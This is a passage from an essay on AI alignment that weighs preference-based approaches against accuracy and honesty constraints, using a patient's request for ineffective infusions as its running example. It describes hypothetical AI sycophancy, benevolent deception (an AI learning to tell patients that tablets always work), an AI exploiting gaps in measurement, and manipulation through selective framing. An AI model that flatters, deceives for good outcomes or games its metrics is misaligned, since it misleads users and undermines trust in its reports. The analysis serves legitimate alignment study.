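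Tessler and colleagues recommend using the system only as part of a larger process, with careful selection of participants and possibly expert testimony. It would then replace the moderator in a deliberative poll, while someone else would brief the participants. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. Tessler's team concedes that people who never meet can't get to know one another, which may be part of why Democrats and Republicans left Dallas on better terms. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, researchers have speculated a great deal about what language models could do for deliberation but have tested relatively little of it.

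### Asking the public how an AI should behave

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let members of the public write the principles for a chatbot. Anthropic already trained its models with a *constitution*, a written list of principles that an AI uses to judge answers during training. In the experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 American adults used a website called Polis to vote on proposed principles and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers wrote a constitution from the statements that had support across groups of voters with different opinions, then trained a model on it.

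The participants did not deliberate in the sense used here. They read short statements and chose to agree, disagree or pass. Polis does not let participants reply to statements, and the organisers gave them no balanced briefing or experts to question. So the process recorded opinions people already had and identified the widely shared ones. It had no step that could correct a mistaken belief about how chatbots work or what a rule would do.

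For many of the principles, it hardly matters that the voters were uninformed. Someone who votes that an AI should not be racist is stating an end, and doesn't need to know how language models work. About half of the public's constitution overlapped in content with Anthropic's own, and the model trained on it showed less social bias in tests than the one trained on Anthropic's, while performing about as well on language and mathematics. But voters need more information to judge a rule about means. If they voted that a chatbot should always agree with a user's doctor, or should never mention a drug's side effects in case it frightened someone, the merits of the rule would depend on its effects, which they had no chance to learn about.

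Stanford's deliberative forums on AI let people learn about and discuss the issues before giving their final answers. In October 2023, Fishkin's Stanford group and Meta brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. Participants answered a survey, read briefing material, talked in small groups by video, questioned experts, and then answered the survey again. Majorities accepted chatbots using past conversations or acting like a human, provided that users were told. In 2025, the Stanford group started another forum, on AI agents that act on people's behalf, with companies including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal.

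Video allows far more participants, because an automated moderator can run many small groups at once, as Fishkin and colleagues had proposed. The question of who writes the briefing remains, and the companies considering the answers have an interest in them. The proviso about telling users shows why the briefing's content matters. Torres knew that he was using a chatbot and still followed its advice. Participants who aren't told of such cases may think that people behave differently once they know they are talking to a machine, and so regard a notice as real protection. Their opinion could then be considered, well discussed and widely shared, yet rest on a factual error about what a notice does.

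## Making accuracy a constraint instead of a preference

Remedies based on information, reflection and deliberation start with people's preferences and are meant to improve them. A more direct remedy is an *accuracy constraint*, which requires an AI to be right about the facts regardless of what its users, raters or voters would prefer to hear.

Suppose Maria, who has painful arthritis in her knees, asks a chatbot to book a $4,000 course of vitamin infusions at a private clinic. She is 80 per cent sure that they will ease her pain. But several good trials have found no benefit, and the evidence supports only a 10 per cent chance that they work. A chatbot designed to win her approval will book the infusions and tell her that she has chosen well.

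### Competence within limits

Kazeev and Phan would give an AI one *objective*, which it should achieve as far as it can, and three *constraints* on how it may do so. The objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem. The constraints are factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Let $G(a)$ measure how well an answer $a$ solves the problem, and let $F$ be the set of answers that satisfy all three constraints. The AI then looks for

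$$\max_{a \in F} G(a)$$

If developers only penalized a false statement by 3 points, the AI would still tell any lie that gained it 5. A constraint excludes the lie from $F$, however many points it would gain. If $F$ contains no useful answer, the AI refuses. Kazeev and Phan treat refusal as a last resort because it satisfies every constraint without solving the problem.

Maria's actual problem is her pain, so a competent chatbot would look for something that relieves it. To do that, it has to know that she wants relief and not, say, the company of the clinic's nurses. Kazeev and Phan accept that the user's goal determines how to measure success. The AI therefore still has to infer the user's preferences to know what goal to pursue, but under the constraint, those preferences don't determine what it treats as fact.

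It also allows persuasion. Kazeev and Phan would let an AI write a sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. By the same standard, the chatbot could help Maria write to her insurer about how badly her knees hurt, but it couldn't claim that trials support the infusions. They admit that people would abandon an assistant that scolded them for wanting a sales pitch. So they ask for a standard of integrity higher than that of the surrounding society, which developers would tighten as institutions allow. A changing standard is hard to reconcile with their description of the constraints as "non-negotiable", although the rule that the AI must never assert what it represents as false stays fixed.

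Laws can conflict with that limit. Europe's "right to be forgotten" lets people have some information about themselves removed from search results. Kazeev and Phan advise developers to read such laws as narrowly as they legally can, and to disclose the omission where the law allows. If a government demands a false statement, the AI can refuse to discuss the subject. If the government also forbids silence, the developer must either obey or leave the market.

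### Checking accuracy without asking for approval

Maria's approval can't measure accuracy, because she would approve of an answer that repeated her own 80 per cent. Kazeev and Phan would instead check accuracy by calibration and forecasting scores. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the claims they consider 70 per cent likely turn out true. But calibration alone isn't enough. If 30 per cent of new treatments work, someone who gives every treatment a 30 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone choose between them.

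Forecasting scores also reward telling the good treatments from the bad. A common one is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the average score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The term $q(1-q)$ comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The other term is zero only when $p = q$, so an AI gets its lowest, and therefore best, average score by reporting the probability it believes. For treatments with a 10 per cent chance of working, a chatbot that says 10 per cent averages 0.09, and one that says 80 per cent to please its users averages 0.58.

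Practical advice needs other measures, such as whether a patient recovers or a business survives. Kazeev and Phan want researchers to choose the measure before the AI answers, so that nobody can later pick one that makes the answer look good. They argue that an outcome, unlike a rater, "cannot be flattered". An outcome can still mislead, because Maria might have got better anyway, like someone who takes antibiotics for a cold. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that outcome data are scarce and that an AI may learn to exploit gaps in the measurement. They wrote a position paper and haven't trained a model this way.

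### Asking what people would want if they were wrong

A developer could try to keep accuracy within the preference-based approach by asking people, "What would you prefer if this belief turned out to be false?" This turns Hume's test of the fruit into a survey question. If Maria says she wouldn't pay for infusions that don't work, the AI learns that she wants them only for relief.

Kazeev and Phan consider this a real but partial improvement on ordinary ratings. The question works only if people's existing beliefs don't distort their answers. Maria may be so sure the infusions work that she can't take the question seriously, or she may imagine infusions that work a little less well than she hoped. Someone also has to suspect which belief is mistaken in order to ask about it.

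Their other reason is that the method still makes accuracy depend on preference instead of reality. From Maria's answer, the AI learns what she would want in each case, but it has to look at the trials to find out which case she is in. The question is useful for learning her ends, but it can't replace an accurate source of facts.

### When a lie would help

An AI trained only to produce good outcomes may learn to deceive people for their own good, which Kazeev and Phan call the "paternalism loophole". They cite psychological research suggesting that people's inflated views of their abilities and prospects help sustain motivation and well-being. An AI might learn that patients take their medicine more reliably when they are overconfident in it, or that exaggeration helps people finish marathon training.

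Suppose that a course of tablets cures 80 per cent of the people who finish it and none of those who don't. (The numbers are invented.) Of patients who are told the truth, 60 per cent finish, compared with 75 per cent of those who are told that the tablets always work.

| What patients hear | Finish the course | Recover |
|---|---|---|
| The tablets cure four in five people who finish | 60% | 48% |
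| The tablets always work | 75% | 60% |

An AI trained only to increase recoveries would learn to tell the lie. Hindsight feedback wouldn't prevent this, because the patients' belief affects how many of them get well, whereas a false belief in the television shop couldn't change the screen's resolution.

Kazeev and Phan describe flattery and benevolent deception as mirror images, since one deceives people to win approval and the other to improve outcomes. They make honesty a constraint so that the AI never weighs a lie against the good it might do. In this example, honesty means 12 fewer recoveries in every hundred patients, which is a lot. But the calculation assumes that the AI is right about the tablets. If it is wrong, an honest account gives a patient or doctor the chance to notice the mistake, which a lie would hide. Patients who discover the lie may also disbelieve the next warning,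 which could be about something more dangerous.

When honesty and a good outcome conflict, Kazeev and Phan would give an AI the same freedom as an honest clinician to choose the framing, emphasis and order of information. The chatbot could stress that the tablets help only people who finish the course, which is true and might restore some of the lost recoveries. But emphasis can also mislead, as it did with the simulated user who heard only selected facts about vaccines. Kazeev and Phan's own definition of honesty rules out strategically omitting information to win approval, so freedom over timing can't extend to withholding something the patient needs for the decision at hand.

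### Replies to other objections

If customers prefer flattery, companies may lose too much business by insisting on accuracy. Kazeev and Phan reply that developers already treat sycophancy as a defect once they find it, and that the harm it does may eventually change what customers and regulators demand. OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update supports the claim about developers. The claim about customers is more hopeful, since people in the experiments on personal advice preferred the sycophantic model.

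Another objection is that combining everyone's preferences is democratic and imposing a standard isn't. Kazeev and Phan answer that a fair procedure can still produce a false answer, and that ratings represent only the people a company had the budget to reach. Their reply is convincing on matters of fact, because no vote can make the infusions work. It is less convincing on how sure an AI should be before it contradicts someone, since the facts can't determine that.

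They answer the charge that accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness are Western values by conceding that any defence they offer comes from within some tradition. But they say the important question is whether a standard can be tested externally. People can test whether infusions relieve arthritis, for example, but not whether growth matters more than conservation. On questions that can't be tested, they would have an AI present the range of reasonable views. They would also let it adapt to local language, customs and law.

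They accept coherent extrapolated volition's move from actual wishes to idealised ones, but object that it still defines the right answer by what people would want. They base their constraints on the claim that accuracy, honesty and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal. They also point out that Yudkowsky's phrase "if we knew more" presupposes an accurate source of facts. An AI that is wrong about the trials can't work out what Maria would want if she knew their results. Developers can test accuracy today, before anyone has solved extrapolation. If an idealised humanity approved of kind lies, an AI that followed its wishes would tell such lies, but the honesty constraint would forbid them.

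This makes a good case for securing accuracy first. Extrapolation is still needed, because accurate facts give an AI the better beliefs $q$ but don't settle what people want for its own sake. The appeal to usefulness also has exceptions, some of which Kazeev and Phan raise themselves. If comforting illusions help some people live well, accuracy isn't always the best means to their ends. The case for being honest with them then has to rest on something else, such as their right to make their own decisions.

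### A narrower rule: don't make errors worse

*Constructive Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, sets a weaker requirement. Under its rule of *epistemic integrity*, an AI must at least not worsen the factual errors underlying people's preferences. It may also help to reduce those errors where there is reliable evidence. The rule is one of several limits on a system that otherwise tries to improve people's well-being.

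Let $\mathcal{B}_{\text{up}}$ be the set of beliefs that influence a person's preferences. Let $b_t^{(j)}$ be one of those beliefs at time $t$, and let $\mathcal{E}$ measure its error against an appropriate standard of evidence. The AI may follow a policy only if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1}^{(j)})\right] \le \mathcal{E}(b_t^{(j)}) \quad \text{for every } b^{(j)} \in \mathcal{B}_{\text{up}}$$

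That is, the expected error in each of these beliefs must not grow from one step to the next.

The right measure of error depends on the kind of belief. The paper suggests scores such as the Brier score for forecasts, and measures of the distance between two probability distributions for beliefs expressed as probabilities. The paper counts only uncertainty that better information could remove, which is the term $(p-q)^2$ in the Brier formula. Maria's error starts at $(0.8 - 0.1)^2 = 0.49$.

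| What the chatbot does | Maria's belief afterwards | Error | Satisfies the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises her choice | 90% | 0.64 | No |
| Books the infusions without comment | 80% | 0.49 | Yes |
| Tells her about the trials | 40% | 0.09 | Yes |

The rule would usually forbid kind lies as well as such praise, because the patients who hear that their tablets always work end up with a less accurate belief about them. But it allows the chatbot to book the infusions without saying anything, so Maria would still lose her $4,000.

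The formula is stricter than the rule in words because it also penalises increases in error that the chatbot did not cause. Suppose the clinic's advertisements raise Maria's confidence to 90 per cent while the chatbot is helping her with something else. Her error has grown, so the formula counts a violation. Comparing her error with what it would have been without the chatbot would fix this.

The paper already makes a comparison of that kind in another limit, on how far and how fast an AI may shift a person's preferences. That limit can hinder correction. If Maria reads about the trials and cancels the infusions a minute later, her preference has changed a great deal very quickly, though her wish for relief hasn't changed. Since the paper separates practical goals from deeper values, a developer could restrict influence on the values and let the goals change with the evidence.

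The rule covers only factual errors, not moral disagreement, and the paper advises caution where reliable evidence is limited. The AI must also infer people's beliefs, because it can't observe them. Nobody has yet built or tested a system with this rule.

### Standards that people negotiate

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preference matching with standards suited to an AI's role, which everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate. For a general assistant, the standard is what a good assistant would do. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, and it puts the person's values ahead of their immediate requests. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make the most informed choice possible without pretending to know which option is best.

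They argue that training on ratings already works partly like this. Developers often ask raters to judge an answer against a standard, such as whether it is truthful, harmless or helpful, rather than by how much they enjoy it. Changing the question helps when raters like an answer they know is false, but not when they can't tell that it's false.

A negotiated standard can also protect something that a majority would vote away. In one of the paper's examples, most users say they would enjoy an AI that can produce copyrighted stories, but a standard could still give copyright holders a veto. Patients and doctors could likewise agree that no number of good ratings makes a false medical claim acceptable.

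Kazeev and Phan worry that people with harmful values would write those values into any such agreement. The same could happen with false beliefs, if most of the negotiators believed in infusions. But people can agree on how to settle a question before they know the answer. Maria and her doctor might both want medical chatbots to follow the results of good trials, although they disagree about infusions. An accuracy constraint that people had agreed to in this way would be more legitimate than one a company announced, provided the negotiators understood what it would do.

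### What developers have written down

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec. The February 2025 version includes the principle "Seek the truth together", under which users make their own decisions and the assistant offers critical feedback when appropriate (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*). In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises" (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). Maria's request contains such a premise, that the infusions will ease her pain.

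These rules aren't all constraints in Kazeev and Phan's sense. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, the February 2025 version put "Do not lie", "Don't be sycophantic" and the rule against factual errors at the user level, and made "Express uncertainty" a guideline. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lets users or developers override defaults at both levels. This is useful because someone may want a character in a story to lie or an opponent to practise debating against. But a default that a user can switch off is still partly a preference. If Maria asked the chatbot only to encourage her, it would have to decide whether she had given up her right to the facts.

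The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude comes closer to a constraint. It makes honesty almost absolute, in that Claude should basically never lie to or deceive the people it talks to, even with a white lie. It also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to encourage them to rely on it only in ways they would endorse on reflection.

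A published rule shows what a company intends. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a framework for how models should behave. The February 2025 version already included a rule against sycophancy, two months before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

OpenAI also tests whether its models follow the rules. In one test, a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. A second model grades the reply using a short written standard, under which only a single haiku passes. Tests like this can detect disobedience in the situations they cover. To learn whether a model is right about infusions, someone has to check its answers against the trials.

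### Who decides what counts as an error

An accuracy constraint gives someone the power to declare other people mistaken. In 1980 most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then showed that a bacterium causes many ulcers and that antibiotics can cure them. A chatbot bound to the medical opinion of 1980 would have told a patient who asked for antibiotics that they were wrong. It would have given everyone else the same answer, and might have discouraged the few people whose doubts led to the discovery.

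Even when the experts are right, correcting people's beliefs can become a way of controlling them. A system that can identify which belief supports a desire can remove the desire by attacking the belief. A company could use that power to sell a rival treatment, and a government could define its critics' claims as errors. Someone who means well may also treat any choice they dislike as proof of ignorance. Kazeev and Phan would publish each version of the constraints with reasons and let researchers, regulators and affected communities challenge it. That makes abuse easier to see, but a challenge could come too late for Maria, who needs an answer today.

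One reply is to correct people only on well-evidenced facts. That covers Maria's infusions, which good trials have tested. If the clinic offered a new, untested infusion, the chatbot should say that nobody knows whether it works. The restriction wouldn't have helped the ulcer patient, because medical opinion in 1980 seemed well supported. It helps to ask what kind of evidence there is. A trial in which antibiotics did no better than a placebo would have been a better reason to dismiss them than agreement among doctors who had never tried them.

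Stating uncertainty deals with more of the problem. If the chatbot says "10 per cent" instead of "they don't work", it allows for the possibility that the trials missed something. It also leaves the decision to Maria's own values. Suppose that relief would be worth $10,000 to her. On her original belief, the infusions are worth

$$0.8 \times \$10{,}000 - \$4{,}000 = \$4{,}000$$

If her chance of relief is really 10 per cent, as the better belief has it, going ahead out of ignorance would cost her $3,000 on average. But if relief were worth $50,000 to her, she would still gain $1,000 on average from it. A chatbot would be wrong to take her decision to go ahead as proof that she hadn't understood the evidence.

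The chatbot can therefore inform Maria without overriding her. It can describe the trials, link to them so her doctor can check them, suggest treatments with better evidence, and book the infusions if she still wants them. Booking them is consistent with the accuracy and honesty constraints, which limit what the chatbot asserts, not which of her choices it helps with. Kazeev and Phan also allow separate safety limits on harmful requests. Such a limit would matter if the clinic told her to stop taking a drug that was preventing permanent joint damage.

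How the chatbot words the facts still matters. *Constructive Alignment* cites experiments by Kahneman and Tversky in which people liked a treatment better when they heard how many patients survive than how many die, though the probabilities were identical. Maria might react differently to "one chance in ten of relief" and "nine chances in ten of wasting $4,000". A chatbot that picks whichever wording will change her mind is manipulating her with true statements. It can avoid this by giving her both wordings.

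She may also refuse to listen. If she has heard about the trials and disagrees, repeating them in every conversation would pressure her without informing her, and Yudkowsky's rule for friends, that her answer settles the matter, seems right. The case is harder if she says at the start that she doesn't want to hear any evidence, because she can't know what she is turning down. The chatbot could tell her that there is evidence which might change her decision, ask whether she wants it, and accept a no. She would then keep her false belief and probably lose her money, but she would know that she had declined to check. A developer who can't accept that outcome would have to make her listen, and would need to justify doing the same to the ulcer patient in 1980.
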